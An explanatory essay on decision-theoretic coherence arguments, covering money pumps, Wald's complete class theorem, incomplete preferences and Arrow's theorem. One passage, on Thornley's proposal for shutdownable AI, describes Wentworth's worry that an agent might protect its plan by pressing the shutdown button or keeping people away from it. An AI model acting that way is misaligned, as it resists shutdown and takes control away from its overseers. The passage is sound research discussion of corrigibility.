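In an experiment published in 2000, researchers told people about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants got angry at Robert for even considering the question. But Yudkowsky points out that better equipment saves lives too, so Robert is choosing between lives whatever he does.

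A hospital might want only to save as many lives as possible, yet fund a programme at $5 million per life and refuse to expand another that would save lives at $1 million each. Funding the first makes sense only if a life is worth at least $5 million, and refusing to expand the second makes sense only if a life is worth at most $1 million, so no single value justifies both decisions. Moving $5 million from the expensive programme to the cheaper one would save five lives instead of one.

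Nobody at the hospital has to believe in this "value of a life". Robert may care nothing about money, but each dollar he spends could have saved lives elsewhere. His choices may also not determine an exact figure. If he accepts everything under $500,000 per life, rejects everything over $600,000 and is never offered anything in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

If programmes are large and can't be divided, a hospital's choices may not fit any single price per life even when it wastes nothing. Suppose the hospital has $10 million. One programme costs $6 million and saves nine lives, and two others cost $5 million each and save six lives each. The hospital saves the most lives, twelve, by running the two smaller programmes, although they cost about $833,000 per life and the one it turns down costs about $667,000 per life. This choice still maximises a utility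 function, the number of lives saved.

If it could fund programmes in part, it would run the large one in full and spend the remaining $4 million on four-fifths of a smaller one. That would save 13.8 lives on average, and a price of $833,000 per life would then fit all its decisions.

A hospital may also care more about some patients than others. Adapting numbers that Yudkowsky uses for trades in fruit, suppose it makes these decisions in three departments:

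- In surgery, it gives up saving eight elderly patients in order to save two children.
- In cardiology, it gives up saving one child in order to save two elderly patients.
- In intensive care, it gives up saving one child in order to save three elderly patients.

Surgery treats a child as worth at least four elderly patients, and the other departments treat a child as worth at most two or three. If the hospital reversed all three decisions, it would save the same number of children and three more elderly patients.

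### Why weights appear

Partial funding restores the price because it makes the set of possibilities convex, which means that any blend of two feasible plans is also feasible. There is a general result behind this. Suppose each plan delivers amounts x₁, …, xₙ of n valued things, such as lives saved in n age groups. If the set of feasible plans is convex and the plan x* is undominated, then there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative and not all zero, such that

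w₁x₁* + … + wₙxₙ* ≥ w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

for every feasible plan x.

When only two things are valued, the proof can be drawn on a graph. The plans that beat x* in both respects fill the quadrant above and to the right of it. The feasible plans fill a region without dents, and none of them lies in that quadrant, so a straight line through x* can separate the two areas. The slope of the line gives the weights. The line can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into that quadrant, so neither weight is negative.

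Conversely, a plan that maximises such a sum with every weight above zero can't be dominated, because a plan that was better in one respect and worse in none would have a higher total. If one of the weights is zero, the chooser may waste some of the thing it applies to without lowering the total.

Without convexity, the weights may not exist. Suppose the only plans save 10 children and no adults, 10 adults and no children, or 4 of each. Saving 4 of each is undominated, but any weights give one of the other plans a higher weighted sum. A hospital that saves 4 of each may want to avoid neglecting either group. On any finite menu, an option is undominated exactly when it maximises some function that increases with every valued thing. One such function penalises each plan for its largest shortfall in any valued thing compared with the chosen plan, and adds a very small bonus for the total.

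A dominated choice therefore rules out any utility function that increases with every listed thing, but not other kinds of utility function. The hospital with the $5 million programme, for example, might be maximising the fame of its surgeons.

### The same result when the future is uncertain

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, proved a version of this for choices under uncertainty. In his version, possible states of the world take the place of the age groups. Consider a hospital preparing for an outbreak that may or may not come:

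| Plan | Deaths if there is an outbreak | Deaths if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile vaccine | 2 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Buy a little | 7 | 3 |

No probability of an outbreak makes buying a little the best plan, though it looks like a sensible compromise. It beats doing nothing only if the probability is at least 1/2, but it beats stockpiling only if the probability is at most 1/6. Tossing a coin to choose between the other two plans is better than buying a little whether or not there is an outbreak, with an average of 6 deaths if there is one and 2 if there isn't. Like partial funding earlier, the coin toss makes blends of plans available.

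Wald compared procedures, which are rules for what to do given the data, by their risk, the average loss in each state. In his definition, as given in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021), one procedure dominates another if its risk is no larger in any state and strictly smaller in at least one. A procedure is admissible if nothing dominates it, and Bayes if it minimises the average risk for some assignment of probabilities to the states. By Wald's complete class theorem, every admissible procedure is Bayes if the problem meets strong continuity and compactness conditions, which roughly rule out sudden jumps and possibilities that run off to infinity. Under these conditions, someone who avoids dominated procedures acts as if she assigned probabilities to the states and minimised her average risk.

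Outside those conditions, some admissible procedures aren't Bayes. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) describes Wald's remedy, which was to include procedures that come arbitrarily close to being Bayes. The 2021 paper instead allows infinitely small probabilities. A Bayes procedure can also be inadmissible. For example, a hospital that is certain there will be no outbreak has no reason to avoid a plan that does worse than another in an outbreak and equally well otherwise.

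Yudkowsky suggests that Wald's theorem is the real argument for expected utility, though he says he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. The theorem assumes a number for how bad each result is, and averages those numbers over coin tosses and data with known odds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that a theorem that assumes probabilities can't explain why anyone should use them, and recommended Savage's theorem instead. Someone who has a number for every result also has no gaps in her ranking of results, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a chooser with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley counts Wald's theorem among those that don't support Yudkowsky's claim.

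### What counts as a loss

All these arguments depend on a list of what the chooser wants. If the $5 million programme saves infants and the $1 million programme saves people in their nineties, a hospital that values an infant's life at least five times as much as theirs is consistent. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that his fruit trades, which leave a trader with three fewer apples and nothing in return, make sense for someone who dislikes fruit. If an apple is worth −2 and an orange −7, every trade is an improvement.

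The argument proves nothing if the list can include anything. Katja Grace (2021) describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If she wanted a short visit, the airline hasn't pumped her for money. Grace points out that a creature that twitches at random might likewise want exactly that sequence of twitches, so any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. An observer therefore has to establish on other grounds what the chooser wants before calling anything waste. This is fairly easy when the goal is money or saving lives, and much harder when it is the dignity of a public ceremony.

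The better plan must also have been feasible. If a donor gave the $5 million on condition that it went to the expensive programme, or if the cheap programme had run out of patients, the hospital couldn't have saved the other five lives. Finding the best plan also takes effort, and Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. A hospital with thousands of possible projects will almost certainly miss some improvement, and it might lose more by looking for it than by missing it.

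### Two careful hospitals

The weighted-sum result also applies to a group's choices if we replace the age groups with the group's members. *Complete Class* treats Wald's theorem as connecting individual and collective decisions in this way. But the result applies only to undominated choices, and a group can make a dominated choice even when none of its members makes a mistake individually.

Suppose two hospitals in the same city, Northside and Southside, each want to run as many programmes as they can. Each decides whether to spend money on poaching the other's nurses. Each cell in the table shows the number of programmes Northside runs, followed by the number Southside runs.

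| | Southside leaves Northside's nurses alone | Southside poaches |
|---|---|---|
| Northside leaves Southside's nurses alone | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Northside poaches | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Southside leaves the nurses alone, Northside gets 3 by poaching and 2 by not poaching. If Southside poaches, Northside gets 1 by poaching and 0 by not poaching. Northside therefore poaches either way, and so does Southside. As a result, they run one programme each when they could have run two.

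Each hospital is consistent, since each maximises its own number of programmes. But the outcome (1, 1) maximises no function that increases with both numbers, because any such function is higher at (2, 2). It does maximise other functions. The four outcomes have totals of 4, 3, 3 and 2 programmes, and (1, 1) has the lowest, so the pair behaves exactly like a single chooser that wants as few programmes as possible, though nobody in either hospital wants that. When we call the outcome a loss, we are judging it by what each hospital wants, and the pair has no wishes beyond those.

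It is also less clear here which outcomes were feasible. The pair could have reached (2, 2) if both hospitals had held back, but a hospital that held back alone would have ended up with nothing. They might sign a contract not to poach, if a court would enforce it, but competition law often forbids such agreements. Whether the pair left value on the table depends on whether an outcome counts as available when it requires an agreement the members cannot make.

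### Waste that nobody can profit from

In his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky explains why outsiders often don't step in and profit when a group wastes something. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* outlines the book, including a chapter on how a society can end up neglecting "obvious low-hanging fruit".

Yudkowsky begins with markets whose prices are predictably wrong. In his imaginary town of Boomville, 20,000 people who believe house prices can only rise compete for 10,000 houses. Ten thousand fund managers expect prices to fall, but they can't borrow a house, sell it and buy it back later for less, as they could with a share. They therefore can't profit from being right, and prices stay too high. If houses were priced too low, the managers could profit by buying them. Yudkowsky calls Boomville's market inexploitable, even though its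 prices are inefficient.

Fees can also let a pricing mistake persist. At one point in the 2016 American presidential election, a ticket paying $1 if Hillary Clinton won cost 60 cents on the betting site PredictIt, while a matching ticket on Donald Trump cost 20 cents on Betfair. Anyone who could buy both would pay 80 cents and almost certainly collect a dollar. But PredictIt charged 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and limited each contract to $850. After taxes, Yudkowsky expected to make little more than $30 from buying the Clinton tickets, and the gap between the sites remained.

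In Yudkowsky's terms, a system is adequate if it turns one thing into another, such as money into years of healthy life, at a rate its members would want. Inexploitability concerns only what people compete for. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who will take on any project that earns two citations per day of work, and funders who will pay for any project that brings enough prestige per dollar. A treatment that would add 100 years of healthy life per dollar, but earn few citations and little prestige, gets neither researchers nor money. A single altruistic researcher can't find a funder for it, and a single altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher.

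Everyone in this example may care about patients, and would press a button to cure them if they could do so without giving anything up. Judged by years of healthy life, the system is still very wasteful. A newcomer who wants to run the neglected project has to compete for grants with people who are better at winning citations and prestige, so nobody can easily gain by correcting the waste. Competition doesn't remove it because people aren't competing to produce years of healthy life.

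## Can a chooser with gaps in its preferences still avoid losses?

Groups violate completeness more obviously than any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's other three axioms. If half of a city council wants a tram line and the other half wants a bus network, the council may have no ranking of the two, even though every councillor has one. No utility function can represent the preferences of a council with such a gap. Whether the gap also leads to losses depends largely on what the council does when it has to choose between them.

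### Why no number fits

Suppose the council prefers a tram line with ten stops to one with nine stops at the same price, and cannot rank the bus network against either line. As with anchovy in the pizza committee's case, the buses would need the same number as each tram line, but the two lines need different numbers. If the council were instead indifferent between the buses and the ten-stop line, it would prefer the buses to the nine-stop line. We could then assign 2 to the buses and the ten-stop line, and 1 to the nine-stop line.

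In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson points out that a gap must differ from indifference in practice. If we took a chooser with complete preferences and merely relabelled all her indifference as gaps, she would act as before and be no easier to exploit. He therefore uses much the same test as Thornley, which is whether the gap remains after some small change to one of the options. He also assumes that a rational chooser's gaps are symmetrical, so if a gap remains when the tram line is made slightly worse, it also remains when the bus network is made slightly worse instead.

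A council that has never discussed ferries doesn't necessarily have a gap in its preferences about them. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it has a procedure for finding any sum. Completeness likewise requires only that a chooser would rank any two options if it compared them. The council has a gap between trams and buses because, even if it compared them, it would rank neither at least as high as the other.

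An observer can still assign numbers to the options so that whenever the council prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. The ten-stop line could get 3, the buses 2 and the nine-stop line 1, but the buses could also get 4 or 0. Each version treats the missing ranking as a fact that the observer hasn't discovered yet. Wentworth objects that some systems have no hidden ranking to discover, because they keep whichever option they already have.

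### A committee for every ranking

Wentworth's pizza committee, in which one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, is one of these systems. We can draw its four options as the corners of a square, with the pepperoni member's utility increasing to the right and the mushroom member's utility increasing upwards. Plain cheese is at the bottom left, pepperoni at the bottom right, mushroom at the top left, and a pizza with both toppings at the top right. Each member vetoes any move that lowers his utility, so the committee can only move right, up, or both. Switching from pepperoni to mushroom would mean moving left, which the pepperoni member vetoes, and the reverse switch would mean moving down, which the mushroom member vetoes.

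Wentworth claims that a committee like this can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. To see why, draw an arrow from each option to every option the chooser prefers to it. Wentworth counts her as preferring B to A whenever a path of arrows leads from A to B. Now put the options in a row so that every arrow points forward. This is always possible because, without cycles, there is some option that no arrow points to. That option goes first, and we repeat the step with the rest.

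If no path connects two options, they can appear in one order in one row and in the opposite order in another. We make enough rows for every unranked pair to appear in both orders, and treat each row as one member's ranking, with later places better. If the chooser prefers B to A, so does every member. If she doesn't rank them, at least one member objects to a swap in either direction. The committee therefore accepts exactly the swaps the chooser prefers to make.

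The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed to produce them. For the four pizzas it is two, because a single member with a utility function would have no gaps. With three toppings, eight possible pizzas and a preference for more toppings, it is three. With infinitely many options, it can be infinite.

Order dimension can differ from the number of people making the choice. A board of twelve, with six who want only pepperoni and six who want only mushrooms, has an order dimension of two. So does a single collector whose only gap is that she can't rank a Fabergé egg against her wedding album. Wentworth suggests that human behaviour in most situations approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers. That may be true, but the construction isn't evidence for it, because it yields a committee for any finite preferences without cycles, whatever produced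 them.

The construction can also handle preferences that depend on history. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after a trip from Washington, but Boston to New York after a trip from Philadelphia. These preferences are contradictory as a ranking of two cities. If we treat "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia" as separate options, the contradiction is replaced by a gap in the preferences, because no trip leads from one option to the other. Wentworth treats markets in the same way, with the distribution of wealth in place of the traveller's route.

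### Committees that gamble

Wentworth left uncertainty as an open problem, but economists had already solved much of it for gambles with known odds. In 1962, Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and showed that, under suitable versions of the others, some expected utility function still agrees with every preference the chooser has. The function also ranks pairs of gambles that the chooser doesn't, so it is a weak utility function for gambles.

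In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how to recover her preferences exactly by using a set of utility functions. According to their theorem, preferences over gambles satisfy versions of transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that the chooser ranks gamble p at least as high as gamble q exactly when

Σ p(o)u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)u(o) for every u in U.

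Each function in U acts like a committee member with a veto. Unlike the members in Wentworth's construction, these members have preferences of definite strength, which can open up trades that rankings alone would leave undecided. Consider John and David, whose committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom and can't rank anchovy against either. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

| | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy |
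|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| David | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap for anchovy. But both will swap mushroom for a coin toss between pepperoni and anchovy, which has an expected utility of 0.5 for John and 0.75 for David. John will accept any gamble between those two toppings with at least a 40% chance of pepperoni.

Members can also agree on a gamble and then disagree however it turns out. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes gets a pepperoni pizza and which gets an anchovy pizza, and the shop adds a free drink to the left box. John and David both prefer the left box, because it gives them the same chances and a drink. Once they open the boxes, one of them will probably want the right box instead. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss a principle relevant to such cases. Roughly,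 one gamble is preferable to another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcome a higher chance.

The set U isn't unique. If a third member joined whose utilities were the average of John's and David's, she would never veto anything they both accepted, so the committee's choices would stay the same. Economists therefore often include all such averages, which makes the set convex.

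When nobody supplies the odds, members can differ in their beliefs as well as their tastes. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from Frank Anscombe and Aumann's axioms. The result is a convex set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world, just as an extra pound was worth more to the farmer in a drought. At least one member of the set must be an ordinary pair of one probability distribution and one utility function. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose separate measures of incompleteness in a chooser's beliefs and tastes, and use a simple investment problem to show how greater incompleteness affects behaviour.

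A veto can protect a group whose members disagree about probabilities. The two friends who disagreed about rain lost 40p between them because each bought a ticket that only he thought was a bargain. If they had pooled their money and each had a veto, they would have bought neither ticket. No other set of bets could have guaranteed them a loss either. Each friend would have expected to gain from every bet the pair accepted, and therefore from all the bets together, which he couldn't expect if the bets were certain to lose money.

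### Swapping across a gap

The money pump for gaps needs only two swaps. The council has approved the ten-stop tram line. It swaps this for the bus network, which it doesn't rank below the tram line. A year later it swaps the buses for the nine-stop line, which it doesn't rank below the buses. It now has one stop fewer for the same price.

This loss occurs only if the council is willing to swap one option for another when there is a gap between them. The pizza committee keeps what it has in such cases, so it would have refused the first swap and kept all ten stops. But that habit can also prevent gains. Suppose the council could swap the ten-stop line for the buses and then the buses for an eleven-stop line. If it refuses every swap across a gap, it never gets the eleventh stop.

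Gustafsson agrees that the two-swap version is a poor scheme for an exploiter. Nothing forces the council to make the second swap, and if it keeps the buses, the exploiter has only traded buses for trams. He argues that the example still shows that the council should refuse the first swap. Giving up ten stops and ending up with nine is irrational, so if the council's preferences are not themselves at fault, at least one of the two swaps must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then the ten-stop line is gone and the council doesn't prefer buses to nine stops, so it must be the first. Whether the first swap was rational can't depend on what the council does a year later, so it was irrational even if the council keeps the buses.

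A rational chooser with gaps in her preferences should not give up an option if doing so might leave her with something worse and can't lead to anything she prefers. Gustafsson argues that this caution can work against her.

### Paying a dealer to go away

Suppose the collector owns the egg, and a dealer tells her in advance about four offers. He will make each one only if she refuses those before it:

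1. She pays $1, keeps the egg, and the dealer leaves.
2. She pays $2, keeps the egg, and the dealer leaves.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1.

If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg and pays nothing. One or two dollars is not enough to settle how she ranks the egg and the album.

She reasons backwards. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, since she has no ranking between the egg and the album with a dollar less. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave her with the album and a dollar less, which is worse than taking the album now, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to the album. Being cautious, she would accept the third offer. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between paying $2 for the egg and getting the album, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore end with her paying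 $2 for the egg, which is worse than paying $1, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to paying $1. So she pays $1 to keep an egg she could have kept for free.

Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. His principle is that being rational can't be a matter of luck, so if some preferences would force a person into an irrational choice in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. He doesn't claim that such dealers are common, and a council that accepts his principle could still reasonably want to know how likely it is to meet one.

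Gustafsson's argument against cycles works without completeness, but his arguments for full transitivity, for the version of independence that expected utility theory needs, and for continuity all assume it. If his argument for completeness fails, most of his case for the other axioms needs revision too.

### Remembering what you refused

The collector's trouble begins with the fourth offer. Gustafsson says the collector might accept the album with a one-dollar charge, even though she has just refused it without the charge. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes never choosing an option worse than one turned down earlier, a policy that rules this out.

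Under this policy, refusing the third offer is safe, because she won't take a worse version of the same deal afterwards. She also won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1. If she refuses the first offer, she will therefore end up with all her money and either the egg or the album. Neither outcome is worse than the egg with a dollar less, and the egg with all her money is better, so by Gustafsson's own rule of caution she should now refuse. The council is safe too, because after giving up ten stops for the buses it won't accept nine.

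Thornley shows that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. With foresight, she would have turned A down only if at least one of them was not worse than A. Say that B is worse than A, so the policy tells her to take C. This would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and she would not have turned A down.

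Gustafsson considers a similar rule, that you should stick to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it. He admits that his argument for completeness fails if rationality requires this, but he doesn't think it does. The collector's only reason not to plan on paying a dollar for the album was that she could have had it for free. By the fourth offer she no longer can, and she doesn't prefer the egg, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational about taking the offer.

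He may well be right, but that doesn't show that she has to lose anything. His argument assumes only that it would be permissible for her to take the worse album, while Thornley's assumes only that she can decline it, which would leave her no worse off by her own lights. Thornley wants to know whether advanced artificial agents will end up with complete preferences, so it matters what a chooser could do to protect itself. This also matters for a council that wants to avoid waste.

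### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley by sketching the theorem that Thornley had said did not exist. He argued for transitivity with his usual money pump against circular preferences. If someone has a preference gap between two options, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, and he didn't expect her to object, since she prefers neither. Once transitivity and completeness were established, the rest would follow from Wald's theorem.

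Thornley answered that someone with a gap may well object, by following his policy. The pizza committee would object too, since one of its members vetoes every such swap. Thornley also pointed out that charging for circular swaps rules out cycles but doesn't establish transitivity. For example, a diner who prefers soup to fish and fish to pie, but is indifferent between soup and pie, has intransitive preferences without a cycle of strict preferences.

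Another reader found a way to exploit this diner. She starts with pie, pays $1 for fish and another $1 for soup, and then accepts $1 to go back to pie, which leaves her $1 poorer. Thornley accepted the example, but noted that it doesn't work if she has a gap between soup and pie, because $1 might not be enough to get her to make the last swap.

The reader then suggested letting her choose between soup and pie at the start. If she picks pie, she will later pay a penny for fish and another for soup, and end up two pence poorer than if she had picked soup. If she foresees this, she will pick soup. She would even pay a penny to have the soup at once and avoid the later offers. Thornley was inclined to call that payment irrational, though she never ends up with something worse than another option she could have had. He had also become less sure that we should assume advanced artificial agents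 know their future trades. Without that assumption, she can be exploited this way, and there may be some reason to expect transitive preferences. This would not threaten a veto committee, because if every member accepts a swap from pie to fish and from fish to soup, every member also accepts a swap from pie to soup.

Yudkowsky compared Thornley's argument to holding up a rock and announcing that Wald's theorem doesn't apply because the rock has no preferences. Thornley replied that we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. The council is different because it prefers the line with ten stops to the line with nine but doesn't rank either line against the buses. Wald's theorem requires a single number for how bad each result is, but the council has only a list of numbers, one for each member.

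### A rule for whole plans

Thornley's policy keeps the council from losing a stop, but by itself it doesn't make the council pursue the eleventh. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a rule that also covers missed gains. He calls a chooser invulnerable if her preferences never force her into a sure loss and she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the chooser discards any available plan that is worse than another, and then any that is exactly as good as one already discarded. She can follow any of the remaining plans, and if several are acceptable later on, she avoids those that an earlier alternative would have beaten. If the council can swap trams with ten stops for buses, and then swap the buses for trams with nine stops, it discards the plan that ends with nine stops. It may keep the original trams,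 or switch to buses and keep them. If the second swap leads to eleven stops instead, it discards the plan of keeping ten, and may keep the buses or go on to eleven.

Petersen proves that this is enough for invulnerability when the sequence of choices is finite and the chooser's preferences stay the same. Instead of transitivity, he assumes only that no chain of options, each ranked at least as high as the next, leads back to its start with a strict preference somewhere along the way. The result also holds under uncertainty, but if the chooser re-evaluates her plans at each step without predicting her own later choices, the probability of an event must not depend on what she plans to do after it. This restriction isn't needed if she reasons backwards using his rule. An existing method of reasoning backwards, which follows each tied option separately, doesn't guarantee the same protection when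 combined with the ordinary version of his rule.

### Does the rule close the gaps?

In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that such a chooser has gaps in her preferences only at the beginning. Once she has somehow picked an acceptable plan, she behaves as if she had complete preferences that favour it. In his view, the rule closes all the gaps at once rather than preventing them from closing.

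Petersen compares the collector to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it prefers hay, because another time it might go to the water. Suppose the collector's choices vary in the same way. Offered the egg, the egg with an extra dollar, or the album, she sometimes takes the album and sometimes the egg with the dollar. If she also varies between the plain egg and the album when those are her only options, she can't be indifferent in both cases, because she always prefers the egg with the dollar to the plain egg.

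Both of them have a point. On a finite list, if the chooser prefers no other option to a given one, that option comes first in some complete ranking that agrees with all her preferences. An observer who watches her go through a single known sequence of choices can therefore always find a utility function that fits where she ended up. He would have to watch her start again to find the gap in her preferences. We can imagine doing this with a collector, but nobody can rerun a council's history to see whether it would have chosen the buses.

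The difference matters to Thornley and Wentworth because Thornley has proposed a way to build AI systems that people can switch off. The agents would have preference gaps between being shut down at one time and at another, so that they won't give anything up to influence the shutdown button. Wentworth worries that an agent that picks a plan at the start might then protect that plan by pressing the button or keeping people away from it. Petersen replies that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this, and that the gaps are meant to stop the agent from wanting to change the odds of a shutdown.

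Earlier choices can also settle gaps when unexpected options turn up. If the collector chose the album over the egg and is then offered the egg for a dollar, the rule makes her refuse, although she had not ranked that offer against the album. Petersen proves that this never happens if no new options appear. If new options do appear, he proves a limit for cases where the options fall into separate classes, with every pair ranked within a class and no pair ranked across classes. In those cases, she can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes.

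Few real gaps divide options so neatly into classes. The collector can't rank the egg against the album, but she would presumably prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album, and she certainly prefers it to the egg alone. The egg plus the money would then have to be in the same class as both. Wentworth's four pizzas don't fit either, because the committee ranks plain cheese below pepperoni and below mushroom but doesn't rank those two against each other. The limit applies to gaps that no amount of money can close, and a city budget may not have many of them.

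### A plan that a committee can't keep

Such a rule is harder for a group to follow than for a collector. Somebody has to remember what the group turned down, and new councillors may not feel bound by refusals they had no part in. If one council gives up the ten-stop line and its successor accepts nine stops, neither council has accepted anything worse than what it turned down itself.

Members may also have reasons to break a plan that benefits everyone. Suppose the pizza committee has pepperoni. The shop offers to swap it for mushroom, and then to swap the mushroom for pepperoni with garlic bread, which both members like. A single chooser with the same gap could make both swaps and get the garlic bread. But once the committee has mushroom, the second member will veto the return to pepperoni. The first member expects this and vetoes the first swap, so they keep their pepperoni but don't get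 the bread. Petersen warns that a group of agents isn't the same as one agent with incomplete preferences.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth now accepts that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy. In the garlic bread case, the members could avoid the loss if they had a way to enforce a contract that stopped the second member from using his veto.

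## Can a voting rule or a weighted sum give a group one utility function?

A committee that needs unanimity can't rank two options when its members disagree about them. Majority voting always picks a winner between two options if the number of voters is odd and none of them are indifferent, but the results for each pair may not form a ranking of all the options.

### Majorities that go in circles

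The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the problem in 1785. Suppose three councillors have to choose a site for a library, and rank the sites as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ashfield | Brook Street | Castle Hill |
| Ben | Brook Street | Castle Hill | Ashfield |
| Cleo | Castle Hill | Ashfield | Brook Street |

Ana and Cleo prefer Ashfield to Brook Street, Ana and Ben prefer Brook Street to Castle Hill, and Ben and Cleo prefer Castle Hill to Ashfield. Each councillor's preferences are complete and transitive, but the majority's preferences are circular.

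Suppose the council owns Ashfield, and a land agent offers to swap it for Castle Hill for £1,000 from the common purse. If the councillors care more about the site than about £1,000, Ben and Cleo vote for the swap. The agent then offers Brook Street for another £1,000, and Ana and Ben vote for that. Finally, he offers Ashfield back for another £1,000, and Ana and Cleo vote for it. The council owns Ashfield again but has lost £3,000. Each councillor was on the winning side twice, but all three would have preferred to keep Ashfield and the money.

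Councillors who foresaw all three offers would stop after the first swap, because a majority prefers Castle Hill to ending up back at Ashfield. But the scheme the dean used on the foresighted academic works on them too. The agent announces that he will first offer to let the council keep Ashfield for good for £1,000. If it refuses, he will offer Brook Street for free, and if it refuses that, Castle Hill for free. Ben and Cleo would accept Castle Hill, so Ana and Ben would accept Brook Street to prevent that. Refusing to pay therefore leads to Brook Street, so Ana and Cleo, who prefer Ashfield, vote to pay £1,000 to keep it, although the council already owns it. Nobody has reasoned badly, but all three are worse off than if the council had refused every offer.

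If three voters each ranked three options at random, the chance of a cycle would be 1 in 18 (12 of the 216 possible combinations). Real voters don't rank options at random, so this figure is a poor guide to how often cycles occur in councils.

In 1953, David McGarvey proved that with enough voters, majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences. A given pattern can be built by adding two voters for each pair of options, both of whom rank the intended winner just above the loser. One puts the pair at the top of her list. The other puts it at the bottom and ranks the remaining options in the reverse of the first voter's order. The two voters cancel out on every other pair, so their only effect is to add two votes to the intended majority. Ten options have 45 pairs, so 90 voters are enough. So an observer who knows only that a large group votes by majority and that its members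 are consistent can't rule out any pattern.

### What Arrow proved

Other voting rules avoid cycles but have other faults. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some fault is unavoidable when there are at least three options. He considered rules that turn the members' rankings into a group ranking, where all the rankings are complete and transitive. No such rule for a finite group of two or more satisfies all four of these conditions:

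- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a group ranking whatever the members' rankings are.
- Weak Pareto: if every member prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the members rank x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

Majority voting fails the first condition, because it gives no ranking for Condorcet's voters. The Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it, fails independence. Suppose three councillors rank Ashfield first, Brook Street second and Castle Hill third, while two others rank Brook Street first, Castle Hill second and Ashfield third. Brook Street gets 7 points and Ashfield gets 6. If the last two councillors move Castle Hill to third place, Ashfield gets 8 points and Brook Street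 still has 7. The group now ranks Ashfield above Brook Street, although no councillor has changed her ranking of those two.

A standard proof of the theorem uses Condorcet's cycle. A set of members is decisive if the group prefers x to y whenever they all do. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. Any decisive set with more than one member can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part votes like Ana, the second like Ben, and everyone outside the set like Cleo. Everyone in the set prefers Brook Street to Castle Hill, so the group does too. If the group also prefers Ashfield to Castle Hill, it agrees with the first part against everyone else. If it doesn't, then by transitivity it prefers Brook Street to Ashfield, which agrees with the second part against everyone else.

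Using independence and weak Pareto, we can first show that any set that prevails on one pair against everybody else is decisive on every pair. One of the two parts is therefore decisive. We can split that part again and repeat until the decisive set has a single member, who is a dictator.

### What Arrow did not prove

Arrow's theorem is about rules that have to work whatever preferences the members have. A particular group may have members whose preferences never produce a cycle, or may use a rule that fails one of his conditions and still yields a ranking. Csaszar and Eklund (2026) make a similar point about firms in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*. Arrow showed that no rule is ideal, but they only want to describe the rules firms actually use.

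They convert each manager's utility for a project into a probability that she approves it, and combine the probabilities according to the firm's rule. They then look for the utility function that would make a single manager approve projects as often as the firm does. If two managers each independently have a 50% chance of approving a project, a firm that needs both approvals accepts it 25% of the time, and a firm that needs only one accepts it 75% of the time. The first firm's utility for each project is close to the lower of the two managers' utilities, so the firm avoids risk more than they do. The second firm seeks risk because its utility is close to the higher one. Neither firm's utility is generally an average of the managers' utilities. Both firms accept or reject projects one at a time, so they don't have to make the three-way comparison that the council fails at.

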